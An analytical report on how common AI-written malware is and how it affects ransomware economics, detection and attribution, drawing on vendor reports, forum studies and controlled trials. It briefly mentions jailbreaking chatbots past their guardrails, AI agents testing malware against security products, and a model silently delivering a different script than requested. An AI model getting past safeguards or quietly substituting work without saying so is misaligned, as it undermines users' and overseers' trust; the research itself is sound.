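VoidLink is one real counterpart to the well-made programs in the example. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that AI's involvement is often invisible in finished malware. Check Point had already advised analysts to assume that AI was involved even when they see no sign of it. That advice is sensible for an investigation but doesn't help measure how common AI-made malware is, because it would count every sample as involving AI.

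Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes another case. In May 2026 the company found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products, including Sophos' own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and some of the output was compiled programs in Rust and Go. Sophos saw no evidence of AI inside the malware the attacker deployed. The same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos learned how the attacker worked only because the development system was on a device it could examine, and it concluded that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can directly show.

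This case also weakens Unit 42's conclusion that malware developers have not yet managed to use AI to get their programs into defended networks. Sophos thought the evidence did not fully support the claim in the agents' notes of near-universal success against the security products. But the attacker was using AI to work on that problem and went on to carry out real attacks.

Counts of AI-made malware can also miss clumsy programs. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that Huntress recovered a script that an intruder had used to map a company's network in an intrusion on 3 June. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Anyone reading the script would suspect that a chatbot wrote it, but if an intruder generates a new script for each job, other companies can't identify it by looking up the hash of an earlier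 one.

Anthropic can avoid the problem of recognising AI-written code, because it can see what people ask its models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used its models to develop malware. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 67% may not hold for all the banned accounts, let alone for criminals in general. The figure also doesn't show whether people used the malware on anyone.

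Guru and colleagues recorded 12% less tool development by the same accounts in the second half of the year than in the first, and 8.9% more searching for user accounts, which attackers usually do after entering a network. Only 54 of the accounts had used a model to help them move between machines, so this was still a minority activity, but a count of malware would not include it.

Unit 42's leaders described the threat in much stronger terms than its study did. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports that at a briefing the day after the study's publication, Sam Rubin, a senior vice president, spoke of a "generational shift in cybersecurity". His colleague Sherrod DeGrippo said that criminals were using AI for malware development "at scale", but Kapko's article gives no figure. The difference in timing helps explain the contrast, since the study's records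 end in mid-2025, while Rubin was worried about AI agents that attackers had begun to use in 2026.

Later reports from the same team support that concern. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe campaigns in which agents broke into systems with standard tools, so there may be little malware to count. Porat and Fakterman (2026), in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure*, describe a campaign that did use custom malware. Both reports cover particular campaigns, and neither gives a newer figure to replace the 3%.

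### What "a predominant part" would mean

IBM predicted that AI-generated malware could become "a predominant part" of criminals' arsenals, meaning a share of all the malware they use. Unit 42 calculated a share of AI-enabled files instead, and Arctic Wolf did not report a total from which to calculate a share, so neither result can be converted into the one IBM predicted.

The counts make it unlikely that recognisable AI-written malware was already predominant among attacks on companies in the first half of 2025. Unit 42 looked for some of the best-known examples among a large vendor's customers and found one gang's ransomware and a few doubtful cases. But that was before IBM made its prediction, and the study doesn't cover AI-written malware that nobody recognised.

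The answer will also depend on whether researchers count files, malware families or criminal groups. FunkSec supplied eight of Unit 42's 12 files, but it was one of five malware families and the work of one gang. If criminals start generating a new backdoor for every victim, as IBM expects, AI-made malware could soon be "predominant" among new files but not among criminals, with a few groups responsible for nearly all of it.

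Malware is used in a shrinking share of intrusions. According to Çıtak (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of the activity it detected in 2025, because intruders increasingly log in with stolen passwords and use legitimate programs. Even if AI had written every piece of malware that year, AI-written malware would have appeared in less than a fifth of the activity CrowdStrike detected.

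Even a random sample of intrusions might not show how common AI-made malware is, because investigators probably often couldn't tell whether a model had written a tool. This problem will grow if IBM is right that AI-written code is becoming harder to recognise. IBM's prediction could then come true without anyone being able to confirm it from the files alone.

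## What cheaper malware means for ransomware groups

Ransomware groups would not necessarily earn more even if AI came to write most of the malware criminals use. They also need a way into a network, people to search it and a victim willing to pay. How much a group gains from cheaper malware depends on how much of its work is writing malware and whether new tools help it succeed more often.

### The labour that faster coding saves

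Suppose writing malware takes a share p of the labour in an attack, and AI makes this work s times faster. Coding then takes p/s of the original labour instead of p, which saves p(1 − 1/s). Computer scientists use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up.

Two invented cases show how much the labour saved depends on p. In both, AI makes coding ten times faster, so s = 10. If coding is 5% of the work, the group saves 4.5% of its labour. If coding is 50% of the work, it saves 45%. With the same people, the first group could carry out about 5% more attacks and the second about 82% more. Better models would hardly help the first group, which would save only 5% even if AI wrote the code instantly.

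The speed-up has to account for the time people spend checking what the model wrote. If AI cuts ten days of coding to one, but testing and corrections take another four, then s is 2, not 10. The savings in the two cases fall to 2.5% and 25%.

p depends heavily on how often a group reuses its tools. Suppose a group carries out 80 attacks a year, and each takes 19 days of labour besides coding. If the group spends 80 days a year on malware that it uses in every attack, coding adds one day per attack, or 5% of the total. If it instead spent 19 days writing new malware for each victim, coding would be half the work. The table gives the labour for one attack, again with invented numbers.

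| How the group works | Without AI | With coding ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses its malware | 19 + 1 = 20 days | 19 + 0.1 = 19.1 days |
| Writes new malware for every victim | 19 + 19 = 38 days | 19 + 1.9 = 20.9 days |

Few groups would spend 38 days of labour on an attack without AI, so few can save 45% by using it. More realistically, a group would switch from reusing old malware to writing new malware with AI, which would raise the labour for each attack only slightly, from 20 days to 20.9. In return, it would get the "ephemeral malware" that IBM expects.

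The formula leaves out the extra income a group could earn if unfamiliar tools got past more defenders. Suppose defenders stop 60 of every 100 attacks, and eight of the remaining 40 victims pay a ransom. If unfamiliar tools cut the number of stopped attacks to 50, there would be 50 victims, and ten would pay at the same rate. Income would rise by 25% for 4.5% more labour. Whether new code has any such effect depends on how defenders recognise it, and the Slopoly case provides no evidence either way.

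### Where the labour goes

Nobody seems to have measured p for a real ransomware group, but leaks and case records give some idea of it. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes thousands of messages that members of the Silent Ransom Group wrote between August 2025 and September 2026. They tracked dozens of victims, haggled over multimillion-dollar payments and directed people in the United States they called "agents". The FBI says members of the group have posed as IT staff to get access to computers inside victims' offices. The archive also contains boasting and abandoned plans, but the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis tied cryptocurrency addresses in it to known extortions by the group.

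For a group like this, p must be close to zero. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly report from a company that helps extortion victims respond, says the group has largely stopped encrypting networks and now steals data directly from cloud services. Because the group no longer needs the malware, this change saves it more development work than any model could.

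Other intruders also avoid writing tools when they can. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, attackers moved between machines in 76% of cases and stole data in 76%. They used some form of command and control in 69%, mostly through legitimate remote access programs. Such a program can do most of what Slopoly did, and the group doesn't have to write or maintain it.

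A group's biggest technical expense may be an exploit rather than malware, as the CL0P gang shows. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) explains that CL0P buys an exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used business software and steals data from as many of the software's users as possible. The exploit for CL0P's first such campaign, in 2021, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions. If AI could find such flaws cheaply, it would save CL0P far more than a cheaper backdoor would.

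Groups that still encrypt files have more use for developers, but their affiliates also use AI for other work. Affiliates are outsiders who carry out attacks with a gang's ransomware, usually for a share of the payment. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an AI-driven intrusion operation run by affiliates of two gangs. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reports that the seven exposed servers also held stolen credentials and 46 builds of encryption programs. Some of those builds may be versions of the same program.

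The same formula applies to any task that AI speeds up. If searching a victim's network took 40% of a group's labour and AI made it three times faster, the group would save about 27% of its total labour. That is about six times what it would save by coding ten times faster if coding were 5% of the work. These numbers are also invented, but they show why Aur0ra's use of agents inside networks could matter much more to a ransomware group than a script like Slopoly.

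### Buying instead of building

Most criminals do not need to write malware because they can get it ready-made. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how this market developed. Customers who bought hacking tools struggled to use them, so a second trade grew up in helping those customers. Cybercrime-as-a-service began when sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the result.

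Marcus Hutchins thinks this market leaves most criminals with little reason to build anything with AI. His essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his site MalwareTech, lists malware, crypters, phishing, developers and access to company networks among the services criminals can buy. They can even buy polymorphism, a feature named in Slopoly's label but missing from its code. Hutchins argues that criminals look for whatever is good enough and easy to maintain, and that nearly all these services are cheaper and more effective than tools a group maintains itself with AI.

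Hutchins gives no prices for the services, but he estimates the cost of replacing a human intruder with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, then widely considered the best model for hacking, on a simulated company network with no active defences. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. He puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 an attempt, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 for each success, and says a criminal could easily hire several people for that.

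The comparison favours human labour less than it seems to. In the third quarter of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's cases was about $1 million, so even $42,000 would be a small expense for a group that expected to be paid. A real network would be harder to take over than the simulated one, but AI work also gets cheaper as models improve, and people with the necessary skills may be hard to find and trust. Hutchins's argument is strongest for standard tools, which many criminals need and one seller can supply cheaply.

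It applies less well to Hive0163, which has private malware and probably its own developers. Groups with in-house developers should gain more from AI than groups that rent everything, because they have more coding to speed up and people who can spot a model's mistakes. The size of that extra gain is unclear, since Interlock already had working tools in several languages.

Malware sellers have the most to gain from AI in principle, because coding is a large part of their work. But if many sellers cut their costs at once, competition will push prices down and most of the benefit will go to their customers. A ransomware group that rents its tools could then benefit from AI without using it, though the benefit would be small if the tools were already a minor expense.

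The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that AI is changing the gap between what people know and what they can do faster than earlier technology did. In cybercrime, however, ready-made services had already let criminals do much of what they lacked the skill to do themselves. AI helps most when a criminal needs something that nobody sells, or that stops working once many people have bought it.

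### What criminals write on open forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, for signs that AI was changing this market. The archive holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. Their search terms included "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having a model write a program from plain-language instructions and paying little attention to the code. They kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

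The researchers ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. It found 122 topics, 11 of which were about AI, and those never had more than 100 threads a month. This probably understates the interest in AI, because when the researchers checked the model against boards devoted to AI on one site, it had failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic.

Two researchers then read and coded 3,202 threads. About 600 came from random samples, half of which were spread across the topics, and a language model had picked out the rest as related to vibe coding. Roughly four in five of the model's picks were relevant, but its other labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong, so the researchers did not use them. They found that the model's picks alone would have been misleading, because vibe coding was a fairly small part of what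 people discussed. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The main finding is that AI helps people who can already code. They used chatbots to fix errors and write routine code, much as they had used search engines and reference sheets. This was often for their day jobs or hobbies. Several said a user has to know what to ask for and how to find the mistakes. Novices got little from the tools and preferred ready-made scripts, which sellers often give away once the scripts become less effective.

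Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or make a backdoor harder to detect. One user posted instructions for disguising malware with DeepSeek, and another replied that such methods would make threat analysts' work easy. Products such as WormGPT, which sellers promoted as chatbots without restrictions, attracted many requests for free access but hardly any reports of success. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT, or tricking it into ignoring its guardrails.

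Jailbreaking had also become harder. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks usually stopped working within a week, and many turned to running open models on their own machines, which were slower and generally much worse. The researchers concluded that guardrails hold novices back, even though determined users can get round them. IBM expects most attackers to use free services or self-hosted models, and the forum evidence suggests that this choice has put them at a real disadvantage.

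AI made more difference to schemes that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. These schemes earn very little from each attempt, so they are profitable only at a large scale. Ransomware groups earn much more from each victim, and the researchers saw almost no discussion of using AI to expand ransomware operations.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. They found that forum users had begun adopting Claude for coding on a large scale in January, as legitimate programmers were also doing. Users had also begun to advertise and request skill in using AI, and some used agents for routine administration.

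The same people still benefited. Most users wanted ordinary code for their illegal businesses, not malware, and beginners complained that they could not get anything useful. Complaints that AI-written code was hard to maintain became much more common. People often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then found they could not make money from it. Many reported falling prices for software work. The researchers described AI's help with coding as a new baseline rather than a source of extra profit, which is what competition among sellers would produce.

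The 2026 sample is weaker evidence than the earlier one because a language model picked 548 of its 575 threads. The researchers had already warned that this method favours long discussions of vibe coding, so the sample may exaggerate how common AI coding had become. But if criminals had been getting much better malware from AI, they would be most likely to mention it in those discussions.

A more serious limit for the Slopoly case is that the study covers only forums anyone can join, not invite-only communities or closed groups such as Hive0163. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking elsewhere, a market for the new tools and methods would probably have appeared on the forums too. That is reasonable for methods people want to sell, but a ransomware group with private malware has good reason to keep an advantage to itself. Investigators learned about Aur0ra's agents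 from its working files, not from a forum. The data also end several weeks before Sophos recovered those files.

The study is therefore evidence against the fear that AI is turning novices into malware developers, but it is consistent with IBM's claim that Hive0163, an experienced group, found AI useful. The researchers found that AI does help experienced developers.

### Hutchins's tests at three levels of skill

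Hutchins reached a similar conclusion by trying to write malware with AI himself. He described two tests in the April 2026 interview that Scholes drew on. In one, he used his more than 15 years of experience writing and analysing malware. In the other, he pretended to know little or nothing about it.

As a complete novice, he tended to get malware that did not work. With a little knowledge of coding and malware, he got programs that ran but relied on very common techniques, so antivirus software was likely to stop them. He said this happens because a model tends to give the answer that appears most often in its training data, and the most common way of doing something malicious is also the one that security products detect best. As an expert, he could hand over dull or slow tasks and finish "just a little bit faster", but the model did not suggest any technique that was new to him.

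These results fit the forum study well, but they are one person's impressions. Hutchins did not say in the interview which models he used, how many programs he tried to make or how he judged them. Experts also find it difficult to imitate novices. A real beginner might overlook an obvious fix or keep asking the model for weeks until something worked.

A test at the Dutch security company Northwave had a different result. In *What a controlled LLM malware experiment reveals about AI driven threats*, van der Beijl (2025) reports that an analyst there used a public model to make working malware in 90 minutes and designed it to evade basic detection. The analyst worked in defence but was not a novice, so her success does not contradict what Hutchins found for beginners. It suggests that people with some knowledge can do better than his middle case, but it is a single success, reported by a company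 that sells protection.

Scholes says that AI lets more people attack but does not let the best attackers do anything new. The tests support only the second claim. If novices get malware that doesn't work, AI has not made writing malware much easier for them. It may have made other tasks easier. Hutchins's colleague Aaron Walton mentioned an intruder who used Claude against Mexican government bodies and did alone what would otherwise have taken a team.

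Hutchins also argued that it makes no real difference to a victim whether criminals spent "three months or three hours" on their malware, because they write it before the attack. That is right for a single attack, but over many attacks, faster coding would make it more practical to use the ephemeral malware that IBM expects. Hutchins would probably reply that criminals could already buy ways to disguise old malware, and that behaviour-based detection catches new code anyway.

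Another reply to Hutchins is that models have improved. ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow* describes tests in which GPT-5's scripts worked in 18 of 20 runs in one environment, which the researchers called a dramatic improvement in code quality. But GPT-5 also had stronger guardrails. It wrote a safer script that did not do what the researchers had asked, rather than refusing the request, and a novice might not notice the difference.

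Improvements in the models could matter more for experts. VoidLink's developer seems to have compressed months of a team's work into about a week, far more than "a little bit faster". Hutchins also expected models to reach their limits before they could replace a human operator. Within three months of the interview, JADEPUFFER's agent had carried out nearly all the technical steps of an attack, although a person had chosen the target.

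### Trials with and without AI

Unlike interviews and forum posts, a controlled trial can show what the same people would have achieved without AI. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 40 people who did penetration testing, breaking into networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The AI group used the coding tool Claude Code with a DeepSeek model.

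Participants earned one to eight points for each security weakness they demonstrated, depending on its severity. The mean score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without it, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. The difference was larger for getting past the outer part of the network. With AI, 13 of 20 people (65%) demonstrated a weakness on an internal machine, compared with three of 20 (15%) without it.

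This effect is much larger than the labour formula would give for faster coding. It resembles the invented case in which the success rate rises, but here AI produced the effect by helping people during the intrusion, not by supplying new malware. The human share of the work still mattered. When the researchers ran the same AI on its own, it scored 76 points, more than the average person with AI, but never got a foothold on an internal machine.

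The trial does not show how AI affects novices, because all 40 participants got into the outer network and none of them was helpless without AI. It also does not show that experts gain as much as everyone else. The highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. Hive0163's members may have more in common with the top scorer than with the average participant.

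AI also made people less careful. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI attacked machines they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 such attempts, and the other group made eight. Criminals attack without permission anyway, but needless attempts could give defenders more chances to notice an attack.

Beginners seem to gain less from AI because they write worse prompts. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people who used AI in a live hacking contest. Those with more expertise wrote more detailed prompts and got better results, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. However, the organisers of such contests choose problems they know can be solved, and participants do not have to write malware that works on a victim's machine.

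No trial published in 2026 appears to have tested the claim about novices directly, by having complete beginners try to write working malware with and without AI. The best evidence so far indicates that AI greatly helps people with some skill during an intrusion, and that beginners struggle to get useful code from it.

### Victims and payments in 2026

The number of ransomware victims has risen, as we would expect if AI were increasing what ransomware groups can do. In the third quarter of 2026, three separate counts reached record levels. Check Point counted 2,830 victims, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks that gangs claimed, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). The security company GuidePoint found 2,760 victims on leak sites, 75% more than a year earlier,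 according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026).

Most of the increase in victims came from growth in the number of groups. GuidePoint counted 112 active groups, up 47% from 76 a year earlier, while the average number of victims per group rose 19%, from about 21 to 25. If AI mainly helped established groups attack more victims with the same staff, victims per group should have risen faster than the number of groups.

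More groups could mean that AI has made it easier to start one, that existing gangs have split up, or that affiliates have started working for themselves. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity Check Point saw, and that the market had never been less concentrated. In Coveware's list for the quarter, attackers who work alone tied with The Gentlemen for the largest share, with 6% of cases each. None of these counts separates newcomers from experienced criminals using a new name.

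Leak sites are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Gangs write the entries without confirmation from victims and often remove victims who pay, so the count can rise because fewer victims pay. In GuidePoint's own negotiations, the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year. If that were true of all victims, and gangs listed only those who refused, the number of entries would rise by about 58% with no increase in attacks. But GuidePoint had only 29 cases in the quarter, mostly severe ones, and about six of those clients paid.

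Coveware's figures suggest a much smaller effect and show how much payments vary from quarter to quarter. The 2025 figures come from SecurityWeek's report on Coveware's analysis, *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*.

| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | About $377,000 | $140,000 | 23% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | Lowest on record |
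| Third quarter of 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 | Just over 20% |

The share of victims who paid hardly changed over the year, while both the average and the median payment more than doubled. Coveware attributes the very high average in the second quarter mainly to a few large payments by victims of data theft, above all law firms that the Silent Ransom Group had tricked by telephone or in person. That group did the most to raise the average and needed hardly any malware, so better malware is unlikely to explain the increase.

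Cheaper malware does not make stolen files more valuable, and what a group steals can matter more than how it gets in. Hinton reports that CL0P named about 71 victims in its latest campaign, but that GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. Most of the stolen files were engineering documents, which put victims under less legal pressure than customers' personal data would have.

Some surveys find that many more victims pay. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid the ransom. This may be consistent with Coveware's figures, because many of Coveware's cases involve only data theft, and those victims can keep working without paying. Sophos also found that 56% of attacks succeeded in encrypting data, up from 50% a year earlier. Better malware could contribute to such a rise, but so could a different mix of victims or slower defenders.

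Insurance cases point to another cause. EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that, among cases where Beazley Security could tell how the attackers got in, the share involving exposed services doubled in one quarter, from 14% to 28%. AI may have helped criminals find or exploit those services, but that would be a different use of AI from writing malware faster.

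GuidePoint does think AI is changing the economics, and it argues that insurers should stop assuming that attackers' limited time protects small organisations, because agents now carry out parts of an intrusion. Hinton describes a campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to attack servers running PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The campaign compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and reached 395 in total. This is good evidence that AI can support large-scale attacks, but not that it explains the record number of ransomware victims. Worms such as WannaCry spread even faster without AI, and Hinton does not report how many of the 395 organisations faced extortion.

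The exposed servers of The Gentlemen's affiliates are a more direct link between AI and ransomware. They show that at least some people working with a leading gang used AI; GuidePoint ranked The Gentlemen as the most active group of the quarter. But attributing all of the gang's victims to AI would repeat the mistake of the withdrawn paper by Siegel and colleagues. To measure AI's effect, investigators would need to compare affiliates who used it with those who did not, or the same affiliates before and after they started using it.

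If GuidePoint is right that AI makes it worthwhile to attack organisations once too small to bother with, the typical victim should get smaller. In Coveware's cases for the second quarter of 2026, the median victim instead grew by half, to 750 employees. A single quarter's cases from one company are not enough to disprove the prediction, particularly when criminals were targeting large law firms.

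## What cheaper malware means for defenders

Cheaper malware may make more work for the people trying to stop ransomware groups, even if it adds little to what those groups earn. Defenders have to recognise the malware and remove the intruders before they steal data or start encrypting files. Investigators also want to know who was responsible. IBM expects AI to make all of this harder, but code that criminals can rewrite at will affects some of these tasks more than others.

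### Recognising code that nobody has seen before

An antivirus company needs a sample of malware before it can write a signature for it. Changing one character in a script changes the file's hash. A signature that matches a stretch of the code can still work after small edits, but probably not after a full rewrite.

Signatures protect later victims but not the first. If a group uses one backdoor against 80 organisations and the third reports it, a signature can protect the remaining 77. But a signature from one attack may protect nobody else if the group has a model write a new backdoor for each victim. Interlock had already done a more limited version of this by altering most of its files for each target.

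A backdoor with new code must still start again after a reboot, contact its server and run the commands it receives, and Windows can log each step. Slopoly used a scheduled task, sent web requests to one server at fixed intervals, and started the Windows command line from a PowerShell script. A model could reword that script without changing this behavior. As Aaron Walton of Expel told Scholes, malware "is constrained as to how it needs to function", whether a person or an AI wrote it.

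Marcus Hutchins argues in the same interview that security companies moved to behaviour-based detection for this reason. Long before LLMs, criminals could defeat a signature by changing "a couple of bytes", and could buy programs that did so automatically. On this view, AI adds little because it helps attackers beat a method that the better products no longer rely on. That is largely right, although many products still check signatures first because doing so is fast and seldom flags harmless files.

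Behaviour-based detection can flag legitimate activity as malicious, a problem that signatures mostly avoid. Some legitimate tools behave like backdoors: administrators schedule PowerShell scripts, and remote support programs contact a server and wait for instructions. A rule broad enough to catch every backdoor would also flag many legitimate scripts and programs, while a narrower rule would miss some backdoors.

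### The PowerShell experiment

The experiment by Pianese and colleagues gives some idea of how much of malware's behaviour stays the same when a model writes new code for it. Four language models wrote scripts from step-by-step descriptions of real malware. The researchers then recorded which of 198 detection rules each script triggered and which the original malware triggered. The rules, from a public collection, flag suspicious actions such as copying stored passwords or creating a hidden way to restart.

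Suppose the real malware triggers rules A, B, C and D, and the generated script triggers A, B, C and E. They share three of the five rules triggered, so the Jaccard index is 3/5, or 60%.

The generated scripts often differed from the originals in their text, but their behaviour was much closer. The best of the four models had a median index of 84.5% and matched the original completely in 48.4% of cases, compared with 31% to 47% for the other three. For all four, the typical generated script differed from its original by a single rule.

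One alert can be enough if somebody acts on it, so a defender doesn't need a complete match. The results therefore suggest that rules that catch human-written malware will usually catch a model's version of it too. Signatures written for the originals, however, would probably have missed many of the new scripts.

This similarity is partly a result of the experiment's design, however. The models worked from detailed descriptions of existing malware, so scripts that followed them would do the same things. A criminal could ask for something that works differently. The study shows that rewriting known malware doesn't hide it from behaviour-based rules, but it doesn't show that AI-written malware in general is easy to detect.

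The test samples were also fairly simple. According to the researchers' description of how they chose them, close to half were single-line commands, and the full scripts had at most about 250 lines. A single command can set off only a few rules, which makes a complete match easier. Slopoly was a broadly similar script, so the samples' simplicity matters less here than it would for a large framework such as VoidLink.

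The researchers had switched off the sandbox's security features so that the malware could run. They measured which rules would have raised an alert, so their results don't show whether a commercial product would have stopped the attack. Their figures also leave out 24 of the 236 test samples, because the real malware in those cases triggered no rules. Behaviour-based detection therefore misses some malware whether a person or an AI wrote it.

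Criminals can also test their programs against behaviour-based products before using them. The attacker whom Sophos discovered in May 2026 used AI agents to do this, and code that takes little effort to write makes such trial and error easier. This may be a bigger long-term problem for defenders than new hashes, because the attacker learns from each failed test which action to change.

### A week of regular messages

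In principle, Slopoly's regular traffic made it fairly easy to notice. It sent a heartbeat every 30 seconds and checked for commands every 50 seconds, so in a week it would have contacted the same unfamiliar server more than 32,000 times. Defenders look for such regular traffic because people don't browse the web on a fixed timetable. The script had a function for varying the interval but never used it.

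IBM found that Slopoly kept the attackers' access open for more than a week. IBM doesn't say why nobody removed it sooner or what security software the server had. Several explanations are possible, and none depends on AI having written the code.

The server may have had no behaviour-based protection. Palo Alto Networks reports that several organisations it investigated had fully installed such protection in one part of the business but had missing or degraded protection in another. The company found that preventable gaps, including this kind, helped the attackers in more than 90% of its cases in 2025.

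The traffic may also have been recorded but never examined. Many legitimate programs contact a server at regular intervals, for instance to check for updates, and Slopoly's scheduled task had the same name as a genuine Windows component. Palo Alto Networks says in its summary of the *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) that its investigators often find the evidence in the victim's logs afterwards, whereas during the attack the victim's staff were trying to piece it together from several unconnected systems.

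Or the software may have raised an alert that nobody acted on in time, which Hutchins thinks is the most common failure. In his MalwareTech essay, he describes companies that turn on every available alert and overwhelm their security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for intrusions, with false alarms. Even after the SOC confirms an attack, other departments may have to agree before anyone disconnects a machine or locks an account, and this can take days.

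The novelty of Slopoly's code is a less likely explanation. The attackers installed Slopoly through a backdoor they already had, so the defenders had already missed at least one of their tools. The backdoor was part of a framework that several security companies had already described publicly. Walton told Scholes that AI-made malware perhaps "gets the job done" where there are no detections in place, and the Slopoly attack may have been such a case.

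### Linking one attack to another

Attribution depends on finding features that unrelated groups are unlikely to share. For example, Interlock ransomware can use a tiny helper program to remove itself after encrypting a victim's files. IBM found the same helper used with a backdoor called Supper and with one version of the JunkFiction loader. Any programmer could write such a helper, but the use of an identical one suggests that the developers know each other or have the same supplier.

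Invented numbers can illustrate how much IBM's ephemeral malware would weaken this method. Suppose two attacks by the same group share distinctive code 80% of the time, and two attacks by unrelated groups share it only 0.1% of the time. Finding shared code then raises the odds 800-fold that one group carried out both attacks, while finding none cuts those odds to about a fifth.

Now suppose the group has a model rewrite its tools for every victim, so that only 5% of its attacks match. Unrelated criminals who ask similar models for similar programs might match 2% of the time. Shared code would then multiply the odds that the group was responsible by only 2.5, and its absence would hardly change them. Analysts might link two unrelated groups or mistake one busy group for several new ones.

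Analysts also look at the servers and internet addresses that attackers use, because attackers may reuse a server for convenience or set one up in a distinctive way. But criminals don't need AI to make much of this infrastructure disposable. IBM's list of addresses associated with Hive0163 includes 33 temporary ones from a service that creates them on request. Code used to be a better clue than addresses because it took longer to replace, but LLMs reduce that advantage.

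The hours at which intruders type commands can suggest their time zone, especially when the activity stops for the same nights and holidays over several months. This was never strong evidence, because people can work at night, and it is weaker when AI agents type the commands, because they can continue while their operator sleeps. Somebody still has to give an agent its target and read the results, so some of the pattern may remain.

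Ransom notes and negotiation sites should remain the most reliable evidence of which gang is responsible, because extortionists need victims to recognise them. A gang can copy another's note, but it can't easily answer messages on the other gang's site. The order in which intruders use their tools also helps identify them, and rewriting the tools doesn't change it.

AI-written code can also contain clues to its origin. Hutchins told Scholes that he had identified the model behind a state-backed group's code, largely because the code used so many emoji. Walton has found scripts full of Russian comments, which may mean that someone wrote the request in Russian. Identifying the model doesn't identify the criminal when millions of people use it, but the company that runs it may have a record of who asked for the code. No company has that record if criminals run the model on their own machines.

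Weaker attribution would mainly hamper the police and companies, including IBM, that track criminal groups over many attacks. It would matter less to victims. Early in an attack, the security team has to remove the intruders whoever they are. Identity matters more if the victim later negotiates with extortionists, because they don't always keep their promises. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers who made promises in 2025, such as to supply a decryption key, kept them in 68% of cases. But by the time negotiations start, the victim usually has a ransom note, which can help identify the attackers.

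### How fast attackers have become

Two figures from early 2026 seem to show that AI is making attacks much faster. In the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases, the time from the initial break-in to confirmed data theft fell from 285 minutes in 2024 to 72 in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, which it described as 65% faster than the year before, implying about 48 minutes in 2024.

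The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes. The median for all cases in 2025 was two days, so the fall to 72 minutes is less dramatic than it sounds. The company's summary, which carries the headline "Attacks Now 4x Faster", says that attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", but the full report says that 22% of intrusions took less than an hour.

The share of intrusions that reached data theft in less than an hour rose only from 19% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. The cut-off for the fastest quarter fell fourfold, from 285 minutes to 72, but this reflects a change in a small share of cases. Intrusions that took up to 72 minutes made up 25% of the total in 2025 and at least 19% in 2024, so their share rose by at most six percentage points. That was enough to move the cut-off so far because few intrusions in 2024 took between one hour and five.

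Both companies linked the faster attacks to AI. Palo Alto Networks cited an AI-assisted attack it had simulated the year before, in which data theft took 25 minutes, and wrote that real cases reflect "this acceleration". It also acknowledged that much of attackers' AI use is invisible to its investigators. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that AI was "compressing the time between intent and execution".

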